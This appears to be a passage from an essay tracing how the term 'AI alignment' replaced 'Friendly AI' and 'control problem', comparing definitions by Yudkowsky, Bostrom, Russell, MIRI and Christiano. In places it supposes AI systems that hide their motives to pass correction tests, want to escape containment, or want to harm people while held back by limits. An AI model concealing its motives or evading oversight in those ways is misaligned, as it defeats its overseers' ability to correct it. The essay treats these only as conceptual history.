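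The first is only partly consistent with Yudkowsky's 2001 document. Bensinger argued that Yudkowsky had been very explicit that friendliness meant good behaviour, however one achieved it, and that MIRI's idea of alignment likewise included boxing and limits on a machine's abilities. Yudkowsky did define Friendliness by outward behaviour, but he also told designers not to rely on force or on limited intelligence, which excludes most of the methods Bensinger had in mind. He subtitled the document *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*, and the first three parts of its design chapter were about different kinds of goal system. It also covered other things, such as a hardware "flight recorder", but readers who thought Friendly AI was about a machine's goals could have got that idea from the document as easily as from the word "Friendly".

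A more accurate complaint would have been that people mistook all of this work for choosing values. Yudkowsky had spent far more effort on how a machine could accept correction than on what it should value, but the name "Friendly AI" did not convey this. The new agenda had much the same emphasis. Soares and Fallenstein thought that restricting a superintelligence's actions "may be quite difficult" and wanted machines with no incentive to escape. They allowed that research on containment "could also prove fruitful", and they included the problem of limiting a machine's impact on the world. By the end of 2014 MIRI had become more willing to consider constraints, but these were not central to its programme under either name.

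Two remarks from 2014 give some support to the idea that people wanted a more neutral term. In February, Muehlhauser said that universities might accept much of the work more easily without the "Friendly AI" label. An online reader of Russell's Edge essay thought that talk of goal alignment could also attract companies. The reader's example was a firm whose trading software rewrites itself. The firm would want proof that the software would still try to make money for it, and might be more interested in an institute that worked on preserving goals than in one that worked on the "friendliness" of AI and human extinction.

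The trading example also shows a drawback of a neutral word. Software that faithfully enriches its owner is aligned with the owner but may be very bad for everyone else. "Friendly" was easy to misread as a description of a machine's personality, but it at least suggested that people should benefit. "Aligned" is incomplete until the writer specifies with what. Soares and Fallenstein added "with human interests", then told readers they would also use "aligned" alone.

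### Why not "control" or "safety"?

Arbital's editors explained "alignment" by comparing an AI to a rocket, which someone has to point in a particular direction once it is built. They wrote that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as though the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. Yudkowsky had already criticised the adversarial attitude in 2001.

It is less clear whether Russell shared the objection. Bensinger recalled that Russell and MIRI both disliked Bostrom's phrase, but Russell later put "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. He may have changed his mind, or Bensinger may have been reporting MIRI's opinion more accurately than Russell's.

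The objection to the word "control" is also weaker against Bostrom than it looks. His control problem included shaping a machine's goals, which is the kind of steering the rocket comparison describes. The comparison fits boxing and tripwires badly, because engineers use those in case they have given the machine the wrong goals. Anyone who thinks such mistakes are likely has a practical reason to keep the word, even if it sounds adversarial.

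Arbital's editors rejected "AI safety" because it suggested something that engineers could add afterwards. They observed that there is no separate theory of "bridge safety", since staying up is part of building a bridge properly. They wanted people to likewise regard good outcomes as part of the ordinary problem of building an advanced AI. Russell had made the same point in November 2014 when he compared value alignment to containment in nuclear fusion. But Muehlhauser was using "AGI safety" that same month, so MIRI does not seem to have had a settled objection to "safety" when it changed its terminology.

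### Why not "value alignment"?

According to Bensinger, MIRI left "value" out of "AI alignment" so that people would not mistake value learning for the whole problem. He also found "value alignment" confusing because it can suggest that people and machines both have values and that the task is to bring them together, whereas people ordinarily think of values as something human. He added that Yudkowsky had used "values" specifically for humanity's true preferences.

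The concern about value learning was reasonable, since Arbital's *Value alignment problem* notes that people sometimes treated "value learning" and "value alignment" as synonyms. The page used "value alignment problem" for the task of producing machines that want to do beneficial things and not harmful ones. This included corrigibility, because a machine might or might not want to interfere with people correcting its code. The page reserved "AI alignment" for the whole subject of how and why to produce good AIs.

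Arbital's editors had not always made this distinction. LessWrong preserves undated revisions of Arbital's main page on the subject. In the earliest, the editors gave "Value alignment theory" and "AI alignment theory" as names for the whole field, with "robust and beneficial Superintelligence" and "Friendly AI theory" as alternatives. They later replaced the first two names with "the alignment problem for advanced agents" and "AI alignment", and made the "value alignment problem" the field's main subproblem. They added the criticisms of "control problem" and "AI safety" only in the newest preserved revision, so those criticisms are a poor guide to what MIRI was thinking in 2014.

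In an Arbital entry last updated on 29 December 2015, Yudkowsky called "Friendly AI" "an old term" and explained it using the new vocabulary, as an advanced AI "successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values". Editors of the LessWrong wiki also wrote that "AI alignment" replaced the term around 2015.

MIRI took longer to give up "value alignment". On 15 July 2016 it added a note to its announcement of the 2014 agenda, which was due to appear in a book under a new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI said it wanted to distinguish this agenda from a second one that it would pursue in parallel, titled "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". If MIRI had decided in 2014 that "value alignment" was too narrow a name for its work, it was not applying that decision consistently nineteen months later. The distinction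 Bensinger gave as the reason probably became firm only after the new word was in use.

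## How "alignment" spread and its meaning divided, 2016 to 2026

When MIRI released its second agenda in July 2016, it had dropped the word "Value" from the title. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, asked how to design learning systems whose behaviour is "aligned with the interests of the operators". In 2014 MIRI had defined "aligned" by beneficial goals. The new wording was easier to apply, because an engineer can usually tell who a system's operators are, but it left out everyone else. Taylor and colleagues also wanted powerful systems to avoid "posing risks to society at large", but they treated this as a further requirement rather than as part of being aligned.

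They cited the 2014 agenda under its new *Agent Foundations* title but kept the old date, so anyone reading the citation could easily think MIRI was using that title in 2014. The retitling made "agent foundations" the name of one research programme, so "alignment" could cover both programmes.

Much of the 2016 agenda restated older worries as problems in machine learning. Taylor and colleagues retold the tank story from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, this time with Soviet tanks in sunshine and American ones under cloud. They wanted a system that would detect that its examples included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and query a person. A technique called active learning does something like this. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples, perhaps one about brightness and one about the shape of the turret. A person then labels a picture on which the hypotheses disagree, such as an American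 tank in sunshine, and the learner discards any hypothesis that got it wrong. Taylor and colleagues warned that the existing guarantees usually assumed very simple hypotheses or new data much like the old, and would fail if, for example, the Soviets began disguising their tanks.

Other topics in the agenda dealt with machines whose objectives are slightly wrong. A system asked to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease might rent some computers, or build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. Designers could penalise large side effects, or make the system stop once it had done well enough. Taylor and colleagues counted this work as alignment, which supports Bensinger's recollection that MIRI meant more by the word than getting the right values into a machine. But Taylor and colleagues thought a solution was unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the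 system failing to think of some strategy.

### From "AI control" to "AI alignment"

In early 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano still used Bostrom's word, "control". *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a page last edited that February, described the blog as speculation about "the design of safe, efficient AI systems". By his own account, Christiano changed his terminology in 2017 after an email discussion with several people at MIRI. Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, the one between engineers and their machine. Christiano renamed the blog "AI Alignment". He later said that he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger intended, and "alignment" came to have two meanings partly as a result.

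Christiano published his definition on 7 April 2018. Two days later Rohin Shah, another researcher, sent out the first Alignment Newsletter, a digest of work in the field. Shah (2019) recalled in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* that the first issue went to Shah and one test recipient, and that the newsletter had 889 subscribers a year later. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, took its name in July 2018. According to davidad's history, the newsletter and the forum made the term "AI alignment" take off. They probably did settle which term specialists used, but their readership was small.

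Large laboratories were also starting to use the word. In November 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out an "agent alignment problem": how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This resembles Christiano's definition but is stricter, because the agent must understand what the user intends and achieve it, whereas Christiano required only that it try. A month later, in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition of "AI alignment", though Christiano's had gained "a decent amount of traction".

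Russell moved in the opposite direction. He put "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeated both the phrase and his argument for machines that are uncertain about their true objective. Bostrom would have classed this approach as motivation selection, and most specialists would by then have called it alignment.

Wikipedia changed its terminology more slowly than davidad's history suggests. The history dates the change to April 2020, but editors that month renamed only a section on "motivation control" within the article on the AI control problem. That August, on Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment* page, an editor called SoerenMind proposed a separate article on AI alignment. Another editor suggested rewriting the article on friendly AI, which was "very out of date", and moving it to the new name. In January 2021 SoerenMind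 was still planning to suggest a new title for the control article, and by June 2022 that article was titled "AI alignment". SoerenMind disclosed having worked in four AI safety laboratories, so the new title is better evidence of specialists' preferences than of public usage.

Bostrom had used "control" to include shaping a machine's goals. In the discussion, SoerenMind also reported that researchers no longer used the word that way and now saw control and alignment as complementary, since people can control a machine without aligning it, and vice versa.

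### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave the example of a human assistant who buys apples for H, thinking H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He counted the assistant as aligned because the assistant was trying to do what H wanted. Knowing more about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI could also build an unaligned one by mistake. Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment" by December 2021, in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research.

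He chose such a narrow definition because he thought bad motives were the most urgent danger, and that preventing them would take quite different techniques from working out what people really want. Shah found this a useful way to divide the subject. A machine that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but they seem much less likely to cause human extinction. It would also probably realise that it should learn more about people's values before doing anything drastic and irreversible.

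Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, liked the division but disagreed about what was urgent. If Dai is right, some of the worst dangers come from machines that Christiano would call aligned. Such a machine might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or sincerely offer them a philosophical argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also asked how a machine could recognise a drastic action before it knew what people cared about.

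Christiano described the definition as "extremely imprecise", because it isn't clear what it means for a machine to try. One critic considered a system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour, but has such a poor theory of behaviour that its inferences are completely wrong. It could be trying to help people and failing, or pursuing something else, and its actions might be the same either way. One way to tell is to correct it and see whether its behaviour changes. The assistant will buy oranges next time, while a machine that just wants apples will not. But a machine clever enough to hide its motives might buy the oranges too, so this test is least reliable in the cases that worried Bostrom most.

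### Good outcomes, however achieved

Yudkowsky defined AI alignment more broadly, as the study of how to develop advanced AIs such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". LessWrong still gave this definition on a page last updated in February 2025. Bensinger calls this sense "outcome alignment".

Christiano at first thought this definition was newer than his own because the original Arbital page had no date. After Dai pointed to a version from January 2017, Christiano accepted that it was older but said this showed only that some people had used the word broadly. That seems fair, because MIRI had by then defined "aligned" in terms of beneficial goals in one agenda and operators' interests in another, so there was no single original meaning for him to narrow.

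Bensinger argued for the broad meaning because he thought researchers should concentrate on the results they want. If they define the field by a machine's motives, they may neglect an approach that works because it doesn't count as alignment. His example was an AI that is superhumanly good at nanotechnology research but too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators. Making an AI inept in this way doesn't improve its motives, but Bensinger considered it a central example of alignment research. He also pointed out that people who call Russia and China "aligned" do not mean that either country cares about the other as much as about itself.

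One commenter found it odd to call a machine aligned if it might desperately want to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it. Bensinger answered that many political alliances are like that. He was less consistent about what the broad meaning covered. He said in one comment that MIRI's idea of alignment included boxing, but in another that he wouldn't necessarily count isolating an AI from outside networks, because that changes the AI's surroundings rather than the AI itself.

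Christiano thought the broad definition was "absolutely terrible", since almost anyone working on AI could claim to be improving its outcomes. Under that definition, alignment would include making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war, much of AI ethics, and even work on making AI more capable, if that happened to improve outcomes. He thought people who used the word this way had no right to complain when others stretched it.

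The two men disagreed partly because they were defining different things. Christiano was describing a property that a particular machine may have, while Yudkowsky was describing a field of research. A field can aim at good outcomes and still study intent alignment as one way to get them. The remaining disagreement is about priorities and about who should get to use a popular word. Bensinger has given up on getting everyone to agree, and recommends saying "intent" or "outcome" whenever the difference matters.

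### Three machines, six definitions

Three hypothetical machines show how the definitions differ. A *thwarted* machine wants to wipe people out but is too limited to do it, and does useful work in the meantime. A *loyal* machine serves an operator who wants to hurt other people. A *mistaken* machine tries to help its operators and everyone else, but misjudges what they want and harms them. The table applies the wording of each definition to the three machines.

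| Definition | Thwarted machine | Loyal machine | Mistaken machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001: actions that benefit people and do not harm them | Passes on its actions, but breaks the design rules | Fails | Fails |
| Bostrom's control problem, 2014: keeping a superintelligence from harming its makers' interests | Passes while the limits hold | Passes | Fails |
| Russell's value alignment, 2014: an objective that matches human values | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
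| MIRI's "aligned", 2014: reliably pursues beneficial goals | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| MIRI's "aligned", 2016: behaviour in line with operators' interests | Passes for now, but not as a lasting solution | Passes | Fails |
| Christiano's "aligned", 2018: trying to do what the operator wants | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Some of these results are debatable. The thwarted machine meets the 2001 definition as long as it is doing useful work, but it breaks Yudkowsky's rule against relying on an AI's limited intelligence. The mistaken machine aims to do what people want but is wrong about what that is, so it meets Russell's definition only if its "objective" is the general aim rather than its mistaken idea of what people want.

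MIRI's 2016 definition classifies the machines the same way as Bostrom's control problem, although MIRI had disliked his name for it. The loyal machine meets the 2016 definition but not MIRI's 2014 one, even though Taylor and colleagues would not have wanted anyone to build it. Christiano's definition classifies the thwarted machine and the mistaken machine differently from both Bostrom's and the 2016 one, because it depends only on what the machine is trying to do.

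### Aiming a machine and choosing the target

The most common complaint about the word "alignment" is that it combines two jobs, making an AI do what someone intends and deciding what it ought to do. A LessWrong contributor proposed calling the first "aimability" and the second "goalcraft". In the contributor's Twitter polls, people divided roughly evenly over which one "alignment" meant. The contributor argued that researchers work on aimability because it produces measurable results and publishable papers, and leave the choice of goals to whoever controls the machine.

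Yudkowsky had made much the same distinction in 2008, when he separated technical failures from philosophical ones. MIRI's 2014 definition covered both problems in a single phrase, with "reliably" referring to making a system pursue the intended goal and "beneficial" to choosing a good one.

Bensinger saw some merit in separating them, because it makes clear that people could also use a well-aimed machine to do harm. But he thought that Yudkowsky would object to the message it sent. Idealistic young researchers might conclude that alignment just means making AI useful to powerful people, and that anyone who wants AI to be good for the world should go elsewhere. Bensinger preferred to admit that the word covers three overlapping projects:

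- getting an AI to try to be helpful
- getting an AI to carry out a few very difficult tasks safely, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything else drastic
- getting an AI to work out how to make the future good, as in coherent extrapolated volition

His objection is about whom the field attracts, and does not show that aiming and choosing are the same job. A better, technical reason not to separate them completely is that some targets are much harder to aim at than others. Designers of the strawberry machine have to prevent side effects, but do not have to settle what a good future is. The comparison with cars also fails for a machine that helps its operators work out what they want, because it is helping to choose the destination.

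### Recent usage

The AI researcher David Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* how the word "alignment" reached the rest of the AI industry. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate a list of fruit into French if a user started the list in the right way, but it did not follow plain instructions because it had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Alignment techniques taught it to act as though it wanted to do what people asked, and that made it a product anyone could use. Many researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem as silly now had to deal with it at work. They also began using "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what they wanted. This is broader than getting it to *want* to, since a model can also fail because it does not know how.

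The word's associations also changed. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to the risk of human extinction. More recently, a researcher told him that they worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". He remarked that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

Krueger thinks the confusion nearly always makes AI seem safer than it is. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model seems aligned to the company's staff, who have no reliable way to check. Or it may mean that the model follows instructions, when the public needs to know whether the model's values are good enough for it to act unsupervised. Even a perfectly aligned AI could serve a firm that cares about profit and not people.

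These are real problems, but people also make the opposite mistake of counting every strange answer as misalignment. In August 2022 an anonymous reader asked Wikipedia's editors to include an "actual example of the alignment problem". The example was a story that an OpenAI model had written on request, about a paralysed turtle whose aunt wants to kill him. Another reader replied that this was merely an unexpected output that did little harm. Strange answers are common, and most have nothing to do with the dangers that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described.

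"Friendly AI" has not entirely disappeared. Editors never turned the old Wikipedia article into one on alignment, and the encyclopaedia still has both. LessWrong's page on AI alignment lists the phrase among other names for the field. One commenter there recently defended "friendliness" as still the best term, arguing that an ant needs humans to be friendly to ants. It doesn't need them to share its goals, and it can't make them safe because they are so much more powerful. The commenter used "friendliness" to mean a disposition and a conscious choice to be kind, neither of which Yudkowsky's 2001 definition required.
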